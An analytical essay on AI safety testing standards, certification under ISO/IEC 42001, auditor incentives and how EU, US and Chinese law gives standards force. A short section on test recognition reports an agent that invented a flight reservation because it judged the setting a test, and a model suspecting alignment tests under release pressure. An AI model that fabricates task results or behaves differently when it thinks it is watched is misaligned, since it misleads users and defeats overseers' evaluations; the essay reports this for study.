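The mathematics gap came from a technical fault. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points. The reading gap came from deliberate choices. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the others used basic instructions. Debugging cannot remove this difference, so a standard would have to specify which approach to use.

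The second exercise, in early 2025, covered refusals of harmful requests in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

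A third model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In one Japanese set of 400 answers, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, but the grading model had accepted 40 of these. It often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Two laboratories could therefore get identical answers to the same prompts and still report very different safety rates if one used human graders and the other used a model.

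The reviewers also had to deal with differences in national law. One prompt was about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues mostly used one run per language and few reviewers, so their numbers are less reliable than their account of what went wrong.

The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One model handled 33–57% of them safely, depending on the language, and the other 14–35%. The two automatic judges disagreed with people more often than in the previous exercise, one in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. This was partly because reviewers had not agreed on the right behaviour.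 Some tasks, such as sending personal data to a doctor, looked harmless to one person and unsafe to another.

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran hacking tests on two open models as part of this exercise. The network published the results in July 2025. The testers changed one setting at a time and were surprised that rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance, and the choice of benchmark affected results the most. The number of attempts also mattered. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the second model did the same on 39.

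In one set of tests, extra tokens stopped improving performance before one million. Less than a year later, OpenAI cited the British exercises, in which performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. The tasks and models were different, but the contrast suggests that a fixed token budget could become outdated before a standard's first review.

Two members of the network, Singapore and South Korea, produced the closest thing to a controlled comparison in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 everyday tasks, such as handling refunds, with confidential information among the files. The two institutes shared the scenarios, the scoring criteria and the judge model, but each built its own testing software. Each ran every scenario ten times per model. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed,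 the best model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed in Singapore but failed in Korea.

That was the largest difference; the other five comparisons, covering each model on each institute's scenarios, showed differences of less than five percentage points. Even in that case, the institutes agreed about safety, with the agent meeting every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's. They differed on how often it finished the job correctly. A pass mark for safety alone would probably have given the same verdict in both countries, but it would have favoured incompetent agents, which may fail before they can leak anything. Baek and colleagues dealt with this by also reporting how often a safety criterion did not apply, which reached 19% for one model in Korea's runs.

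The United States took part in the first exercise but not in the later ones. The exercises aimed to improve methods and did not decide whether any developer could release a model.

### Tests that wear out and models that notice them

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing leading models when they all score near the top. GSM8K had probably reached that point when the institutes used it in 2024, as the network acknowledged at the time. Questions can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces answers it could not have worked out. In its 2026 guidance, the network tells testers to check for both problems and suggests keeping questions or answers private.

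Secret test questions are hard to include in an open standard. National bodies can hardly approve questions they have not seen, and published questions may end up in the next model's training data. A standard could instead specify how to build, check and retire a set of questions, and leave the questions to a trusted organisation. The online essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly proposes that companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many models and share only the results. In the meantime, companies would agree on common methods for running public benchmarks.

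When testers replace the questions in a test, the new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. METR faced this problem when it expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, and it re-tested models with the new tasks and software. A standard could require similar re-testing, but this would add some expense and would be possible only while testers still have access to the older models.

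Models that recognise a test are a harder problem because they may behave differently in ordinary use. In the Singapore–Korea study, such recognition was rare and appeared only in a flight-booking task. When the booking site failed to open, one agent invented a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much more test recognition in GPT-5.5 when it led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, compared with 0% of samples without that pressure.

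A standard can require testers to look for these signs and publish what they find, but testers may still miss suspicions that do not appear in the model's written output. The network calls measuring such suspicions an open line of research. A good score may therefore show only that the model behaves well when observed.

Standardised reporting can help even while these problems remain and thresholds are missing. If a laboratory publishes the success rate for each task and the number of tries, regulators can recalculate the result for as many tries as they expect an attacker to make, whether that is ten or 100. Documentation helped the institutes trace the cause of Singapore's low score in 2024. OpenAI makes a similar case for Apollo's result, since readers can see both the correct answers and the reason to be cautious about them. But a full report does not commit a developer to withholding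 the model, and reporting also depends on access, since Apollo could count the signs of suspicion only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning.

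## How conformity is audited and certified

Anyone who reads a safety-test report has to trust the people who wrote it. Older industries handle this with a chain of outside checks, and AI companies have begun to use the same chain for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it held a certificate for the standard from Schellman Compliance, a private certifier. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman, and accreditation bodies in other countries check ANAB's work.

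### The accreditation chain

Each kind of checker must meet its own standard. The EA Certification Committee's *EA/CC FAQs* (2014), which answers questions from European accreditation bodies, also separates certifiers of management systems from certifiers of products.

| Who checks | What they check | Standard for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | How an organisation runs its processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
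| Product certifier | Whether a product meets stated requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Testing laboratory | A sample or system, using a stated method | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Accreditation body | Certifiers and laboratories | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Accreditation bodies have no higher authority to accredit them, so they evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass accept each other's accreditations. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run these arrangements mainly for certifiers, and a sister body ran them for laboratories. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), a single non-profit registered in New Zealand replaced both on 1 January 2026 and kept existing recognitions in force. AWS tells its cloud customers in its *ISO 42001 FAQs* that Schellman's certificates are valid in every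 country with an IAF member. This recognition is among accreditation bodies, so a government that wants to accept foreign certificates for legal purposes usually makes a separate agreement with the other government.

Only management system certification, the first row of the table, is much use for frontier AI so far. A product certifier needs requirements that a product can pass or fail, and a laboratory gets accreditation for particular test methods. Standards bodies haven't finished either the requirements or the test methods for dangerous capabilities, so the AI certificates that developers advertise are for management systems.

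UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification to BSI after assessing BSI's technical ability in a pilot programme. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) announced this on 27 January 2026, although BSI (2025) had already reported it on 17 November 2025. BSI was first only under the UKAS scheme, since Schellman had certified AWS under American accreditation a year earlier. BSI already had Dutch accreditation and added ANAB's in March 2026 (BSI, 2026).

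BSI also represents Britain in ISO, so it both helps write the standard and sells audits against it. Accreditation is supposed to guard against such conflicts of interest, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers impartiality as well as competence. But a firm can sell AI audits without accreditation. BSI's press release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial reason to say so, but a buyer would still do well to ask who accredited the auditor.

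In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management. The rules cover conflicts of interest, the scope of certificates and audit length, with worked examples. Without them, a certifier competing on price could save money by sending fewer people for fewer days. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that auditors in this new market also need specific competence criteria. AWS and Anthropic both received their first certificates before these rules existed.

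### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers

The auditor examines how the company manages AI. Anda Bologa writes in an overview for CEPA, a think tank, that companies have to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. The audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, covered areas including data management, human oversight and supplier management, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*.

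Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. Before BSI grants a certificate, the client must fix every major nonconformity but needs only an acceptable plan for minor ones, according to BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification*. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* describes this cycle for the company's own certificate. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

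CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but OpenAI's inclusion is doubtful. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows certificates for information security and privacy but none for ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not mention one either. CEPA is mistaken about OpenAI unless the company obtained its certificate later in the year.

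The others' certificates apply to particular products or activities:

- AWS's first certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers.
- Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft also has certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* names its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app.
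- Anthropic lists the standard for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface.
- IBM's certificate covers the management system for its open Granite models, as reported by Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

Most of these are services for customers, so a model used only for a company's own research could easily fall outside them. A certificate may also cover a company that uses models it did not build. For example, A-LIGN (2025) certified Automation Anywhere, a software company, for a scope that includes other firms' language models. That certificate concerns how Automation Anywhere manages those models, and A-LIGN did not have to test whether they could help with a cyberattack.

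The same limit applies when a frontier developer is the client. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Suppose a developer's policy is to test whether every new model will help with biological weapons. An auditor can ask for the test records, check who approved the release and interview the people involved. But the company may have followed its policy and met the standard even if the testers tried only a few simple prompts. CEPA likewise notes that certification does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

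The models behind an AI product can change while its certificate stays in force, as Copilot's did. Between its first certification in March 2025 and its next audit, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. The auditor recorded no nonconformities, which is reasonable for a management audit because Microsoft had a process for reviewing new suppliers.

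Certifiers can be blunt about these limits. EY CertifyPoint (2026) states on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, that auditors work from samples and that the certificate is not meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". ISO/IEC 42001 is a different standard, but auditors check it under the same general rules, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

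### Suspension and withdrawal

BSI can suspend a certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet requirements, or if the client refuses the regular audits. A client can also request a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension. If the client fixes the problem, BSI restores the certificate; otherwise BSI withdraws it or reduces its scope. The Norwegian certifier DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* gives clients 21 days to appeal in most cases and sets a normal limit of six months on suspensions under many schemes.

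Accreditation bodies can also suspend certifiers. UKAS's *Sanctions* says a suspended certifier must stop providing accredited services and tell its customers, and usually has three months to recover its accreditation. Certificates it has already issued remain valid unless it turns out to have issued them incorrectly, although a client's certificate may lose its support if the client's annual audit falls due during the suspension. UKAS publishes the names of sanctioned organisations but keeps the reasons confidential, so customers may not know whether the problem affects the certificate they rely on.

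Neither kind of suspension takes a model off the market. A developer that lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could keep selling the same model unless a law or a customer made the certificate a condition of sale.

### Reusing evidence along the supply chain

AI products often combine the work of several companies. A hospital might buy a software firm's note-taking tool that runs an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers. At present, each company in the chain may need its own audit. Microsoft tells customers they can use its certificate in their own assessments, but they still have to hire an assessor to evaluate their own organisation and their Copilot setup.

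The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to try to make more of this evidence reusable. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard and the testing company Nemko, but not Anthropic, Amazon or Meta. Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, with one layer of specifications for requirements and guidance and another for carrying out assessments.

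Companies would use only the modules relevant to their part of the product. In the hospital example, the model developer would show that it met the modules for models and pass its evidence to the software firm. The firm would then only have to show that its own work conformed, and the hospital could check both sets of evidence. OpenAI, which helped found Appia, wants third parties to do the checking and hopes that institutions in different countries will accept one another's work.

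This could reduce repeated paperwork, but test results do not always carry over from a model to the product built on it. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when it had a better harness, so evidence about a model with few tools could understate what it can do in an application with many. Appia would have to specify which changes invalidate earlier evidence. In its launch announcement, it promises clear boundaries of accountability but does not explain how it would handle such changes.

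### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more demanding plan. Independent auditors would use non-public information to verify frontier developers' safety and security claims, and would judge their practices against relevant standards. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, which the proposal also treats as a source of risk.

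Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.

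AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could not rule out such deception from a sample of records and interviews. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an AAL-2 audit could give well-supported reasons to think a model was dangerous.

Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors might need to examine a model's internals, its training, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and the views of staff. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect some of this, especially against model theft. The proposal would therefore let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or have an AI system summarise material that the company cannot share directly.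 Auditors relying on a summary would also have to trust the system that produced it.

Developers usually grant outside testers access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to choose their own measures and publish at least a summary, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. They also want conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review before the annual one is due.

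To oversee the auditors themselves, the proposal also calls for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the AI body's standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know how limited present access is, but their employers could gain business if companies bought more audits.

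### When the audited company pays

A company that hires its own auditor can often replace it with a more agreeable one. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

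Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit annual audits since 1996. The plants chose and paid the auditors. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Still, plants in the study that remained under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

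The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

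Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, or fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put 59% of readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, often with results just under the limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants in the new scheme. This suggests that the change in incentives mattered, and that the result did not come simply from more honest firms joining.

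The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. False reporting continued at a lower level, with 39% of the reported particulate readings in the new scheme just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

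### The PIP breast implants

In the Gujarat case, auditors were producing reports that suited their clients, whereas Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its auditor. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, assessed PIP's quality system under EU medical device law. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not inspect the business records or have the implants tested. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone.

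Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left to national law the question of when a patient could claim damages from a certifier. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

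The EU tightened its rules in 2017 with the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. These checks target the weakness PIP exploited, which was that it knew when inspectors were coming and could prepare its paperwork and premises.

### Applying these remedies to AI

An auditor could make the equivalent of an unannounced visit by buying access as an ordinary customer and testing the model the company actually sells. This could reveal a developer that had submitted a safer version for its official audit. It would not reach models that the company uses only internally. It also would not solve the problem of models that recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that did not arise with PIP's silicone.

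Repeat measurements would be harder to apply to AI. The college staff who repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of misreporting. Singapore and South Korea got very different success rates for the same AI model on the same scenarios, though neither had any reason to cheat. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second laboratory, it might lose money for eliciting more from the model than the other laboratory did. Laboratories would need a common test method before auditors' pay could be tied to repeat measurements.

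Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the experiment's first year, and each could measure smoke and waste water. Far fewer organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and some already work for the developers they would audit. The plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity, so the experiment cannot show whether honest reports alone would change a developer's behaviour.

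The central fund looks easier to transfer. Developers could pay into it, and an independent body could assign and pay the auditors, which would at least stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such alternatives to having audited companies pay their own auditors. But if contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could stop paying.

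## How law turns a voluntary standard into a duty

A developer cannot opt out of a statute the way it can stop paying into a voluntary audit fund. Lawmakers can give a standard legal force by copying or citing it in a law, treating compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law, or protecting companies that follow it from lawsuits. China's government also issues some standards that are compulsory from the start. The method determines what a company risks by ignoring the standard and who controls updates to its text.

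### Copying or citing a standard

The first American car safety rules, from 1967, took much of their content from existing standards, many of them written by the Society of Automotive Engineers. Copying a standard into regulation gives the government control over the wording and lets anyone read it for free. But when engineers improve the original standard, the improvement has no legal effect until regulators amend their own version.

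A law can instead name the standard, as British plug regulations do with BS 1363. In 2008, after a wave of recalls over lead paint, the US Congress made ASTM F963, until then a voluntary standard from the private body ASTM International, compulsory for toys sold in the United States.

Congress also had to decide what would happen when ASTM revised the standard. A law that cites one edition goes out of date, but accepting every new edition lets a private body change legal duties. Congress compromised by making a revision compulsory after 180 days unless the product safety regulator objects within 90 days that it does not improve safety. Legislators would need a similar arrangement for AI tests. Otherwise developers might have to keep running an old test that no longer suits newer models.

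### Safe harbours

A safe harbour legally protects companies that follow a standard without requiring anyone to follow it. For example, a 2018 Ohio law gives a business sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

Texas's 2025 AI law includes a narrower version. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially follows NIST's risk guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework.

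The incentive a safe harbour creates is only as strong as the company's fear of being sued. A weak standard can also leave the public worse off, because injured people may lose their claims and get little extra safety in return. For example, a safe harbour for following ISO/IEC 42001 could protect a developer whose tests were poor but well documented.

### China's mandatory standards

China divides its national standards into mandatory ones, with the prefix GB, and recommended ones, with the prefix GB/T. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard.

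GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025, along with government measures that require online services to label such content. The standard specifies how. The text of a label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, and a label at the start of a video must stay up for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". Services must also add a label to the file's metadata for software to read. An inspector can check most of these requirements with simple measurements, which would hardly work for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

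The main Chinese safety tests for generative AI are in a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Under its predecessor, a 2024 technical document, providers were supposed to sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. These tests mostly concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, not dangerous capabilities. Although the standard is only recommended, a company that ignored the tests would probably have trouble launching a public chatbot in China, because providers have to go through a security assessment and register with the internet regulator.

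### The European route, step by step

Since 1985 the EU has used a technique called the New Approach, in which legislators write essential requirements in general terms and private standards bodies supply the technical detail. The AI Act applies this approach to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 17 requires providers of these systems to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for matters such as design, testing and monitoring. EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the Act, sets out in more detail what such a system needs.

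The Commission began the process by formally asking the standards bodies to cover specific legal provisions. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and an updated one in June 2025.

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, then did the drafting, with Commission officials as observers. Its draft of EN 18286 was ready for public enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed the standard's publication later that month.

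The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act and found it unsuitable, because its purpose and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act, and JTC 21 had more to write than if the EU had accepted the standard.

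Adoption by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect under the Act. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that they could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". So the Commission assesses each finished standard before accepting it. For AI it uses its own staff, though it often hires consultants in other fields. Their checklist includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. Officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

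If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, also dates the citation to October. The process took about three years and five months from the first request. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

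Citation creates the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that, in practice, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities. If an inspector thinks a company that follows a cited standard has still broken the law, the inspector has to show why. The presumption covers only the legal provisions that an annex to the standard matches to its clauses. For example, a recruitment-software company that fully follows EN 18286 has to show separately that its product is accurate.

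Lawyers could dispute how far the presumption of conformity applies even to EN 18286. Article 40 of the Act attaches the presumption to the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which the European Commission listed in its 2025 request as Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which is a separate obligation on the provider. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 also mention a presumption for obligations of this kind, so legislators apparently meant to include them, but they did not change the main sentence of Article 40.

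### What happens to a company that ignores the standard

Harmonised standards remain voluntary, so a company may meet the legal requirements in its own way. It must then describe its solution in detail in the technical documentation the Act requires, and it cannot rely on the presumption of conformity if an authority challenges its compliance.

For some products, providers that don't fully apply the standards also need an outside assessment. A provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as remote face recognition, can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A similar rule applies to regulated products that contain AI. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. When the product contains AI, manufacturers can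 use that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements.

Providers of most other high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own compliance whether or not they use the standards. The main disadvantages of not using them are the work of justifying another approach and the risk that a regulator will reject that justification.

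Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or produce a standard that does not adequately protect fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity. Those that do not must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent, which makes common specifications harder to depart from than a harmonised standard. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

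CEN and CENELEC have missed deadlines, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use its power to take over the drafting. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Taking over might not have been much faster, since the Commission would have needed the same scarce experts.

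### The missing standards and the postponed duties

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. By late October 2026, it had cited only one standard, EN 18286. The main documents in the table come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards office published in July.

| Area requested | Main document | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
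| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 | In development; enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
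| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft among the main documents | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The finished standard covers how a company organises its work. The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are the most likely to contain test methods, are still missing. ISO and IEC are developing a document on measuring the accuracy of language-processing systems, and the Europeans could adopt it if it fits the Act.

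The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Legislators cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing conformity. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or law enforcement, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

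Legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to wait for the standards, so CEN and CENELEC can no longer delay the duties by finishing late. If a standard is still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without it, unless legislators amend the Act again.

The postponement will exempt some systems for much longer. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect are exempt unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. A company could start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027, leave the design alone and keep selling new copies without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

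The amended Act also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and existing product law together. These could spare companies duplicate tests and paperwork, but many of the experts needed to write them are still working on the first set.

### Frontier models are mostly outside these standards

All ten areas concern high-risk AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. A frontier model is not high-risk under the Act merely because it is very capable. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the high-risk duties fall mainly on the software company, as the tool's provider.

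The model's developer must still agree in writing with the software company on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. But the agreement is meant to help the recruitment tool comply, so the software company would need to know about the model's errors and biases and would have little reason to ask whether the model could help design a biological weapon.

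The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and these would carry the same presumption of conformity. But the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption. The EU therefore has a legal mechanism that could attach real consequences to a common safety test for frontier models, but no standard to apply it to.

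If the Commission did make such a request, the experience with EN 18286 suggests that the resulting standard might take more than three years. Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, was also relatively easy because JTC 21 could draw on decades of similar standards in other industries.

### Who may write the law, and who may read it

A privately written standard becomes harder to treat as purely private once it gives companies a legal advantage. The EU Court of Justice addressed this issue in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (case C-613/14). A Dublin builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre, and the stone swelled and cracked the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text written by a private body.

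In 2016, the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. The standard was part of EU law because the Commission requested it, supervised the process and decided whether to publish the reference. But the legal presumption that came with meeting the standard did not settle whether the stone sold in that case was of good enough quality under Irish contract law. A buyer of an AI system might also have a claim even if the seller had followed every standard.

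The Commission tightened its procedures after this judgment. It revised its template for requests, gave officials new guidance on checking standards, and now publishes references in the Official Journal's legislation series instead of the series for notices.

After that ruling, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal (case C-588/21 P). It ruled that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they were part of EU law. The Court did not decide whether standards could have copyright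 protection.

The European Commission (2024) acknowledged in an October decision that the public might obtain harmonised standards by requesting access to documents. This is still less convenient than ordinary legislation, which anyone can download. People have been able to make such requests for EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026.

The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but copies of the drafts can be expensive. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), listed an English version of the draft on AI risk management from €173.40. At that price, ten drafts would cost a small company more than €1,700.

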